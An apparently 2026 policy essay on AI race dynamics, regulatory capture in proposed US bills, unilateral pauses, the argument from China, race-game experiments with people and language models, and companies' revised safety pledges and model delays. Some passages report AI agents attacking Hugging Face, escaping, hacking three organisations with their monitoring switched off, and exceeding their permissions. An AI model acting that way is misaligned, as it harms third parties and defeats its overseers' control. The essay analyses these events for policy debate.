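When Amodei published his essay in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. This objection is about regulatory capture, in which an industry turns its regulator to its own advantage. A company can do this by securing rules that are too expensive for smaller rivals to follow or too weak to constrain the company itself.

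Rules with fixed compliance costs risk locking out smaller developers. If evaluations cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it, and one with $500 million pays 4%. Anthropic's thresholds exempt most companies with less than $500 million in revenue. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, fewer competitors make the race slower and safer, so locking some companies out might make the race less dangerous while leaving more power with those that remain.

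Anthropic's draft gives more support to the worry about weakness. The June framework offered legislators several options. One would let a regulator forbid a company to deploy further models because it hadn't published a required report or because its evaluator was unqualified. Another would make the regulator go to court. The October draft chose the court option and reportedly allows a halt only for an imminent catastrophe. It also omits automated AI research as a ground for blocking a model, although the framework lists this among the four main risks. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that the draft would stop every other federal agency from halting a model. That would suit Anthropic, which lost access to two of its own models in June.

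Anthropic's draft bill is still stricter than what some competitors want. The evaluator OpenAI proposed couldn't block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

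The FRONTIER Act has some protection against capture. A verifier must show that it is independent of the industry, and can lose its licence if it approves a model whose risks turn out to be unacceptable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the verifiers' independence. However, the developer chooses and hires its verifier. The bill also makes verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so their main incentive to be careful would be the threat of losing their licence.

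Jayapal's framework is harder for incumbents to use to their advantage. It would put a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a safety specialist on company boards, and would stop a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. Those conditions could lose it votes, because a legislator who wants safety tests for AI would have to accept reorganising the industry to get them.

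### Small and open-weight developers

The FRONTIER Act uses tiers to place fewer duties on smaller developers. Every developer above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model, but only those with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years need an annual audit, and only those with at least $10 billion need a verifier. Both upper tiers also have a revenue test. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model for hospitals would have few duties, if any.

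But the official in charge of the thresholds can only raise them, not lower them, presumably because Trahan and Obernolte wanted to reassure small companies that the rules wouldn't later extend to them. If a developer in 2028 can train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computation needed today, the model might fall below the threshold, and Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it. Anthropic's suggested capability threshold would handle this case better, provided that someone tests models below the computing limit.

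Jayapal offers smaller companies less relief, since even a firm worth far less than $1 billion would need a charter. Her framework doesn't define "AI company", so a five-person business selling a scheduling assistant can't tell whether it would need a charter.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a suspension can't recall the copies. An order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but it doesn't appear to bind an unconnected person who had already downloaded the model. The bill does, however, treat publishing the weights as a possible "substantial modification", which would require the developer to make a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk before publishing.

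For open-weight models, requiring permission before release protects the public much better than a power to block them afterwards. It would also burden open-weight developers most, since they would have to show that a model is safe even after other people have removed its safeguards. Jayapal's framework and the Sanders–Casar bill could require such permission for the most capable systems. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would leave developers freer to publish, but with a greater risk that the government acts too late.

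### Slow agencies and rivals abroad

Amodei concedes that legislation moves far more slowly than AI, and in June he thought governments' early actions were at least a year behind. He also accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Anthropic learned from its own voluntary safety policy that minor requirements could take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks weren't covered. A legislature may need years to amend a law, whereas a company can rewrite its policy in a month.

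The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers at least a year to publish their safety plans. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the first plans might not appear until March 2028. To keep up with AI development, the Act would have private verifiers choose their own tests, and a verifier would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. This could work if enough good verifiers existed. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that most of what such a system needs hasn't been built yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

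Sanders and Casar deal with slow agencies by stopping advanced development until the new agency is ready. Delay would then cost developers money instead of exposing the public to risk, so developers would have a strong reason to help the agency get started. But an agency that hadn't approved any models couldn't be blamed for a bad one, so officials might take a very long time to feel ready.

One objection to licensing is that foreign competitors might not wait for an American licence. The FRONTIER Act would cover a foreign developer that does business in the United States, but not one that sells only in its own country. Neither the Act nor Anthropic's draft fully answers the objection. To address it, Amodei's essay proposes that democracies adopt compatible safety rules, share advanced chips with each other and deny them to countries outside the group. Sanders and Casar would make it American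 policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, backed by export controls.

Their bill depends most on foreign cooperation, because it would stop American companies from developing advanced models at all. A rule that restricted only the release of models would put American developers at less of a disadvantage against foreign competitors, but it would do almost nothing to slow the race to build self-improving AI.

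## The case against slowing down

Some opponents of a slowdown think calls for one are mistaken or self-serving. Others think AI might kill everyone and would welcome a worldwide pause, but argue that a careful developer shouldn't be the only one to stop.

### Those who would not slow down at all

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* records President Trump's answer in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He added that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, told the laboratories they could slow down without asking anyone. That is true, but Amodei was asking others to slow down too, and in Gan's model slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule.

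Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to the leading firms setting the rules. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reported that some critics saw the same risk of regulatory capture in the rules Amodei wants. A limit on pace could protect the leaders even if it cost nothing to follow, because a company that started a year behind would stay that far behind if every company had to improve at the same speed.

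Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doubted that the industry needed a general slowdown, though in August he had called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

These critics also worry about lost benefits. If a stronger model would find a treatment two years sooner, delaying that model means that patients who die in those two years miss the treatment. But pacing would leave today's models on sale, and many companies have barely begun to use them. Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI as saying that he still meets Fortune 100 companies that haven't adopted coding agents at all. Those companies could gain a great deal even if frontier models stopped improving, but that wouldn't help patients whose treatment only a stronger model could find.

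The objection that a slowdown would increase market power also conflicts with the objection that it would help China. A slowdown that applies to everyone protects the leaders, but if it applies only to the leaders, their rivals can catch up. Critics can fairly object to either effect, but the same rule can't have both effects on the same rivals.

### Plan A and Plan C

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes the danger far more seriously. In October 2026 he published *Against SURA*, an attack on a strategy he named "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects its rivals to continue. Its employees, including those who work on alignment, should quit even if they think their company is better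 than its competitors. A country that sees the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for others. Alexander objects that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race goes on anyway.

He divides the alternatives into two groups. Plan A is any strategy that works towards a global pause. *Introducing Plan A*, which he published in July, describes a version from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips and both know where every existing chip is. The agreement is meant to be impossible to cheat, so neither country has to trust the other.

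Plan C is everything else. In practice, the careful companies try to stay ahead. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a critic of the plan, describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) as building the dangerous system with as much lead time as possible, working on its safety, and releasing it "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies get there.

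Suppose a careful developer is eight months ahead of two careless ones. It trains a powerful system and keeps it internal for six months, using it to help with alignment research. It then releases the system two months before a rival would have released something worse. If the careful developer had shut down instead, the two careless ones would be level with each other, and neither could wait six months without falling behind.

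Alexander prefers Plan A but doubts it will happen, and he thinks a large share of the futures in which people survive come through Plan C. He would therefore campaign for Plan A while preparing for Plan C. A global pause needs public concern, informed politicians and ways to verify compliance. Plan C needs companies with plenty of people who care about alignment, and SURA would remove those people from the companies.

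Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues against slowing down on economic grounds. He says extra monitoring and delays cost money, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. If he is right about that, a company that paused now would use up some of its lead before its models were dangerous and have less left once they were. Mechanize, a company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.

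The six-month delay is the difficult part of Plan C. The developer has to know how far ahead it is, although it can't see its rivals' unfinished models. It must also hold back a finished product while paying for computing power. If it thinks it is eight months ahead but is only five months ahead, it won't discover the mistake until a competitor launches.

### Can a careful company stop and start again?

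Irving thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving proposes that one frontier developer stop its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too, defining the pause to suit its own teams. The developer would move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if its pause didn't lead others to pause.

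Some invented numbers show how much this changes. Say the chance of catastrophe is 25% if the careful developer keeps racing, 35% if it quits for good and nobody follows, and 5% if its example leads to a general pause. If the chance of a general pause is *q*, quitting lowers the risk when

5*q* + 35(1 − *q*) < 25,

which means *q* has to be more than one in three. Now suppose the developer returns to the race when nobody follows, with a shorter lead and a 28% risk. The 35 in the formula becomes 28, and the pause is worthwhile once *q* exceeds about 13%. Someone who thinks a general pause is unlikely, as Alexander does, could reject quitting and still accept Irving's pause.

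A company might prefer to promise that it will pause only if its rivals do. Irving doubts that this promise would be clearly easier to obtain, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and why, which companies seldom do. His own proposal, in which the developer pauses first, has a similar problem later, when the developer must decide whether any rival has followed. A rival might stop its largest training run but continue small experiments, and people at the paused company who wanted to resume would have a strong incentive to call that cheating.

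Mowshowitz objects that Alexander treats actions as helping one plan at the other's expense when many help both. He thinks extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, but he expects resignations accompanied by public warnings to help on balance. Jacob Coxon gave such a warning when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune (2026), two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he said. One of them, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

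Amodei's essay on pacing appeared days after Coxon's resignation. The timing is weak evidence that the resignation prompted the essay, since TheWrap reported that Amodei attributed his growing concern to self-improving AI and cited the attacks by OpenAI's models. Still, Coxon's resignation drew a great deal of attention, and the company lost only one researcher. Hubinger stayed, and his statement carried weight partly because he still worked there. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported a similar admission from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that no laboratory had solved alignment, and it carried weight partly for the same reason. Alexander's argument is much more persuasive about people like Hubinger than about an engineer whose job is to make the next model more capable. When that engineer leaves, the company slows down a little and loses no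 safety work.

### How good does the lead have to be?

Alexander told Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that a really good version of Plan C has at least a 90% chance of working. He puts the overall chance of doom at 25%, and reasoned that because a really good version would be much better than what he expects to happen, its risk should be a little less than half that. He reached this figure by scaling down another guess, without estimating how long alignment takes or how much of it a company could finish in the time available.

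Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one group to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz is less certain that it would fail. He agrees with Alexander that success would look like a series of stopgaps that hold long enough for AI to take over the alignment research. But he can see several ways to arrive at a 90% chance of disaster. The stopgaps might not work even if a company applied them well. Companies might well apply them badly, judging by the standard of work inside them. People might also align the systems and then use them in ways that ended just as badly.

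Buterin disputes the premise that the right people are leading the race. He thinks Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist calls to build AI first and dominate, since both assume that "we are the good guys" and must hurry before the bad ones become dangerous. He says he has only medium confidence in this view. If two developers each consider themselves the careful one, both may be unable to use a lead for safety work.

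Alexander has since stressed how much he agrees with his critics. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he wrote that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause negotiated among the most careful companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree. He and his critics still disagree about what a careful company should do if that happens. Mowshowitz thinks it is wrong to work on something that might kill everyone, even if someone else would do it otherwise. He also grants that weighing harms and benefits might at some point justify such a wrong. Anyone who accepts that has to return to the estimates of how valuable a lead is.

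### The argument from China

For governments, the less careful rival is usually China. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), collects examples. Vice President Vance warned that if America paused for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, said that a country that fell behind on AI would fall behind everywhere.

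Another version of this argument is meant for people who worry about alignment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead over China so that it could later "cash in" part of it for safety. Alexander's Plan C is the same strategy applied to companies instead of countries.

Alexander doesn't think that China is a reason to reject safety rules. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an earlier essay in which he estimated that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that safety regulation would add no more than 1% to 2% to the cost of training. If the rules took 2% of America's computing power, the ratio would fall from 10 to 9.8. He considers export controls on chips far more important, estimating that they could move the ratio anywhere between 1.7 and 30. He therefore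 finds it inconsistent to oppose safety rules for fear of China while supporting chip sales to China. The Trump administration has come close to this position by resisting regulation while allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

That calculation works for testing, reporting and security rules, but a halt would give up much more than 2%. If American companies stopped training for a year and Chinese companies didn't, a ten-to-one advantage in chips wouldn't improve the American models during that year. The argument for a unilateral pause has to rest on something else, such as how quickly China could make use of the time.

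### How long a lead lasts

Arbel and Tokson doubt that a country can keep a lead in AI for long, because knowledge spreads to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept quiet about its methods. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek also built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, a model that Meta had released for free.

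Others copy more directly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become the favourite target by November 2026.

If Chinese developers depend on copying American releases, an American slowdown would slow them too, which weakens but doesn't remove the argument from China. They could use the pause to catch up, and some are already close enough to matter. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, was able to compromise the Firefox web browser, according to the same issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter. A pause that bound only American companies would leave that ability available.

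Knowledge leaks are also a problem for Plan C. A country or company that hopes to use an eight-month lead for alignment must keep its methods secret and its weights safe from spies throughout that time.

Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which both depend on factories, capital and skills that are hard to write down. They conclude that America should look to chips and electricity for a lasting advantage. Their argument shows that a clever training method won't stay exclusive for long, but it leaves open how long a hardware advantage might last, and chips already support much of America's lead.

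They also think self-improving AI would give a durable advantage only if the improvement were exponential, and they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power. The evidence has changed since May. An amended version of Anthropic's prospectus warned that the company "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. This forecast comes from an interested party, and even dramatic acceleration needn't be exponential.

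An eight-month lead can mean a small or a large advantage in ability, even when both sides improve at the same rate. If ability grows by one unit a month and the rival is at 10, the leader is at 18. Two years later the rival is at 34 and the leader at 42, and the advantage has become fairly minor. If ability instead doubles every four months, the leader always has four times the rival's ability. The value of the lead then depends on whether a fourfold advantage would let the leader do something irreversible within eight months.

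### What winning would mean

Companies can at least win customers, but Arbel and Tokson see no end point in a race between countries, because a rival that loses today can catch up next year. The only lasting victory would be to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission, though politicians who speak of winning rarely say they mean any of these.

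*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that if superintelligence did give one side a decisive advantage, China might attack before the United States built it. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless, but this could change if one saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself. Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that America would escape such an attack and could then impose its safety rules on Beijing or disarm it without unacceptable harm. It also assumes that an American government with that much power would care about alignment and wouldn't use the power against its own citizens. Whichever country built superintelligence first might also lose control of it, and then neither would win.

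Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of the paper's three authors, had argued in 2025 that racing isn't even in a country's own interest. In their view, its supporters underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives. A race leaves less time for alignment research and encourages secrecy, while espionage could quickly wipe out any advantage from racing. The claim is stronger than the usual appeal to the common good, because even a government that cared only about its own citizens would have a reason not to race.

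It is unclear whether China is racing. The paper finds little sign of a race in China's public statements and actions, and none of the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. Alexander has likewise described China's strategy as following the leaders quickly and focusing on applications.

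Public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government with a secret programme would also avoid talking about it. The paper cites an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to discuss superintelligence, but it also cites a December 2025 article in *Nature* on China's plan to lead the world in regulating AI. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents.

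The AI Futures Project thinks China might accept a pause. China's leaders also worry about the speed of change and can't rule out catastrophe. They are behind, too, so an enforced tie would improve their position. By the same reasoning, the United States has more to give up, and a president who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything will be harder to persuade than China's leaders. If he races on that belief, China may start racing too, even if it wasn't before.

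## Does competition make developers discount safety?

Almost everyone in these disputes assumes that having a rival makes a developer less careful. Two studies published in 2026 put people, and then language models, into a small artificial race and counted how often they took risks to get ahead. The companies' record since 2025 is harder to interpret, because the same companies have both weakened their safety promises and accepted expensive delays.

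### A race for 100 points

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the study. Each player ran a company in a technology race against one other player. In every round, both simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. They could see each other's earlier choices and progress. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 0.2 probability of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds.

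Players earned points in every round, and Unsafe always paid better.

| Player's choice | Points if the rival chooses Safe | Points if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end, the player with more steps won another 100 points, worth £2, or the two players split them if they were level. But a winner could still lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in four rounds out of ten had a 24% chance of losing everything. Losers always kept their points.

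Even a small shortcut raises a player's expected score under these rules. Two players who choose Safe throughout a nine-round race get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, she wins by half a step and can expect about 99 points. Even when the maximum chance of a setback is 90%, hers is only 10%. But if both choose Unsafe throughout, each can expect only about 7 points.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. They had also expected a player's taste for risk, which they measured beforehand with a gambling task, to affect the player's choices, but it didn't.

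They then searched the data for other patterns, which makes chance findings more likely. The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In the fullest analysis, a player who is level with her rival, and who would choose Unsafe half the time after both chose Safe, would choose it an estimated 65% of the time if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Another analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless throughout. The effect was then about half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

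The evidence about race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the same player is estimated to choose Unsafe about 57% of the time if she is a step behind and about 43% if she is a step ahead. But if she has just chosen Unsafe herself, she is estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again when ahead than when behind. Players who choose Unsafe often also tend to be ahead, because Unsafe moves them faster, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that put her there.

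The experiment has a bigger limitation as a test of whether competition causes carelessness. It had no comparison group that played alone, so it can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition and how much came from the extra points players got in each round they chose Unsafe.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a team that included Fernández Domingos and Han had language models play the game against copies of themselves. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds.

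| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but didn't play like a person. People varied widely and mostly responded to their rival's last move, while the models tended to follow narrower patterns of their own. Claude Opus 5 responded far more to the risk than people did, choosing Unsafe on nearly every turn when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

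Pham and colleagues also ran races between three, four or five copies of two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of decisions when it was leading, 30% in the middle and 33% in last place, which fits the idea that falling behind makes a player reckless. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85% of the time in any position. The instructions affected choices more than position did. When the prompt gave GPT-5-nano's company a risk-loving executive, the model chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). In the two-player game, changing the executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised a model's rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

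It is unclear how well the models understood what they were doing. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. That model wasn't one of the seven, but the result suggests that a plausible series of moves may not reflect a strategy.

These games leave out much of what a real company faces. Nobody outside the game suffered from an Unsafe choice, and a human player could win at most £5 on top of the £2 fee. Players had no safety staff to object, no regulator and no way to talk to each other. They also saw each rival's choice after every round. Developers can't see each other's precautions, so a chief executive can't directly copy a rival's shortcut, though she may assume that her rivals are taking one. The human experiment makes it plausible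 that people match a rival's recklessness even at some risk to themselves, but we can't infer from it how strongly the same impulse affects a company.

### Promises with an exception for rivals

Companies have put some of their reasoning about rivals in writing. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more dangerous. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that has no such requirement.

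The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* explained that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released one at least as good. The company argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

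OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks from its models, says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

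There is a reasonable argument for such exceptions when the danger is misuse. An attacker needs only one model that will help, so a second dangerous model adds less danger than the first. The argument doesn't apply to harm that models cause by their own actions. If one company's billing agent corrupts its customers' invoices and a rival's agent does the same to other customers, the damage adds up. And if two models each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing the second raises the total chance of one to nearly 4%.

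These policies are the most direct evidence that competition affects safety decisions, because both companies wrote that they could change their own requirements in response to a rival's conduct. But the policies only permit such changes, and a company may never make them. Besides competition, Anthropic blamed the lack of agreement about federal regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

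Anthropic's safety work continued after it dropped the pledge. In February it had set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and meeting the goal didn't require delaying a model. The old pledge mattered because it would have applied even when a delay was expensive.

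The change may also have made agreements between companies harder. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credited the company with admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises. But he argued that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them damaged trust in Anthropic and coordination among companies and governments. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm's commitment to safety slows its rivals only if they believe it.

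### Safeguards switched off indoors

A developer under pressure might keep its promises about released models but save time on safety for the ones it uses internally, which outsiders rarely see. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Chan thought missing safeguards were potentially a factor in some of the year's incidents, though he didn't name a specific incident.

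OpenAI has admitted that it deliberately left its safeguards off for the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, Gioino reported. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies.

Some of this can be explained without competition. Testers who want to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack have to switch off the filters that would make it refuse, and a company without rivals would do the same. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic also left its safety monitoring off, since monitoring a model doesn't interfere with testing what it can do. OpenAI did have monitoring, but Gioino noted that it failed to flag what the agents were doing. Haste could explain these gaps, as could a belief that nothing could get out of a test.

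People who have worked inside the companies are better placed than outsiders to know whether competition makes developers discount safety. Jacob Coxon and Jon Benton both resigned, and Coxon accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Resigning is a sacrifice, which makes it more convincing than an anonymous complaint. But the people most worried about safety are also the most likely to resign, so their views may not be typical. The 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* still worked at frontier companies when they described the pressure not to slow down alone. Their letter is good evidence that staff feel this pressure, but showing that it changed a particular decision would require knowing which test somebody shortened and why.

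### Six delays

Several times in the second half of 2026, developers held back models that they could have sold, so competition does not always determine whether they release a model.

| Company and action | What came before | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models (August) | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks of that training |
| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments (August) | Its models' break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks |
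| Meta delayed a Muse model (disclosed by September) | Concerns about safety and security | A later launch |
| OpenAI paused training again (September) | Another escape by its agents | No fixed end date |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Worrying results in internal tests | A planned October release |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model (November) | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks |

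Three of these delays followed an attack or an escape. They show that a developer will stop for a while after something has gone wrong in public, but not that it would stop because an adviser warned of the danger. Each company also had a commercial reason to stop, because customers were unlikely to trust agents that had just attacked somebody else. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's first pause covered training aimed at deployment and lasted only two weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a pause of several weeks in some training environments.

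OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence against the claim. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions, and OpenAI gave up a public release planned for the following month. A company that cared only about launching first might have released it anyway. But OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers wouldn't want an agent that exceeds its permissions, and another failure would have been especially damaging a few months after the Hugging Face attack.

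Meta's delay is the hardest to assess. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present it as proof that companies can manage by themselves.

Anthropic's November delay is the strongest case, because the company says that no incident caused it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had postponed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities, until at least January. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it was also pausing the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using newly trained models to help with research on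 their successors, which restricts the part of the race that outsiders can't see.

Anthropic used the six-week pause to move staff. UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following. The company had also dealt with more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses, which gives some idea of how many it had previously left unaddressed. Smaller research projects continued, so it lost less than six weeks of progress. Anthropic said it would extend the pause if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

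Amodei described the holdups in launching models as "costly delays", but Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If investors routinely rewarded caution, one of the main pressures to hurry would be weaker than developers claim. One day's trading isn't enough to show that they do, especially for a company that had been on the stock market for less than two weeks and had just raised $81.3 billion. Investors might react differently to a longer delay that let a rival take Anthropic's customers.

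In June, Anthropic warned that a pause by one company would change who leads without bringing about the wider deliberation needed, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", Quartz (2026) reported. Mowshowitz read its October prospectus as also ruling out slowing down alone. Anthropic paused alone in November anyway, though for six weeks and on terms it can change at any time. It had dropped a promise to pause in February, so a company's written policy is a poor guide to whether it will pause.

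### Does a good example spread?

Competition might also make developers safer, as Amodei's idea of a race to the top implies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes three ways this could happen. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that a developer publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes rivals to adopt similar practices. And when a company publishes detailed analyses of its risks, the public can oversee the industry better.

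His evidence is mostly about recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

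This is plausible, since frontier companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name a specific practice or rival in this account, and he is judging his own strategy. A company can also show interest in a practice without adopting it. Anthropic was willing to give up revenue for its choices, but the race to the top also requires other companies to copy them.

In a convincing case, one developer would adopt a costly practice before the others, and at least one rival would follow without a new law or a recent disaster to explain it. The rival would also keep the practice once it became expensive. Anthropic could supply some of this evidence by publishing a list of its practices, when it adopted each one, and when recruits mentioned them to other companies. If companies that lost recruits over a practice adopted it sooner than companies that lost none, Amodei's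 explanation would look much stronger.

Safety frameworks come closest to meeting these conditions. OpenAI and DeepMind developed frameworks after Anthropic published its scaling policy, and Mowshowitz, who otherwise criticizes the policy harshly, credits Anthropic with prompting them to do so. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act later turned the idea of a framework into law. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said that parts of its plan "have played out as we hoped, but others have not".

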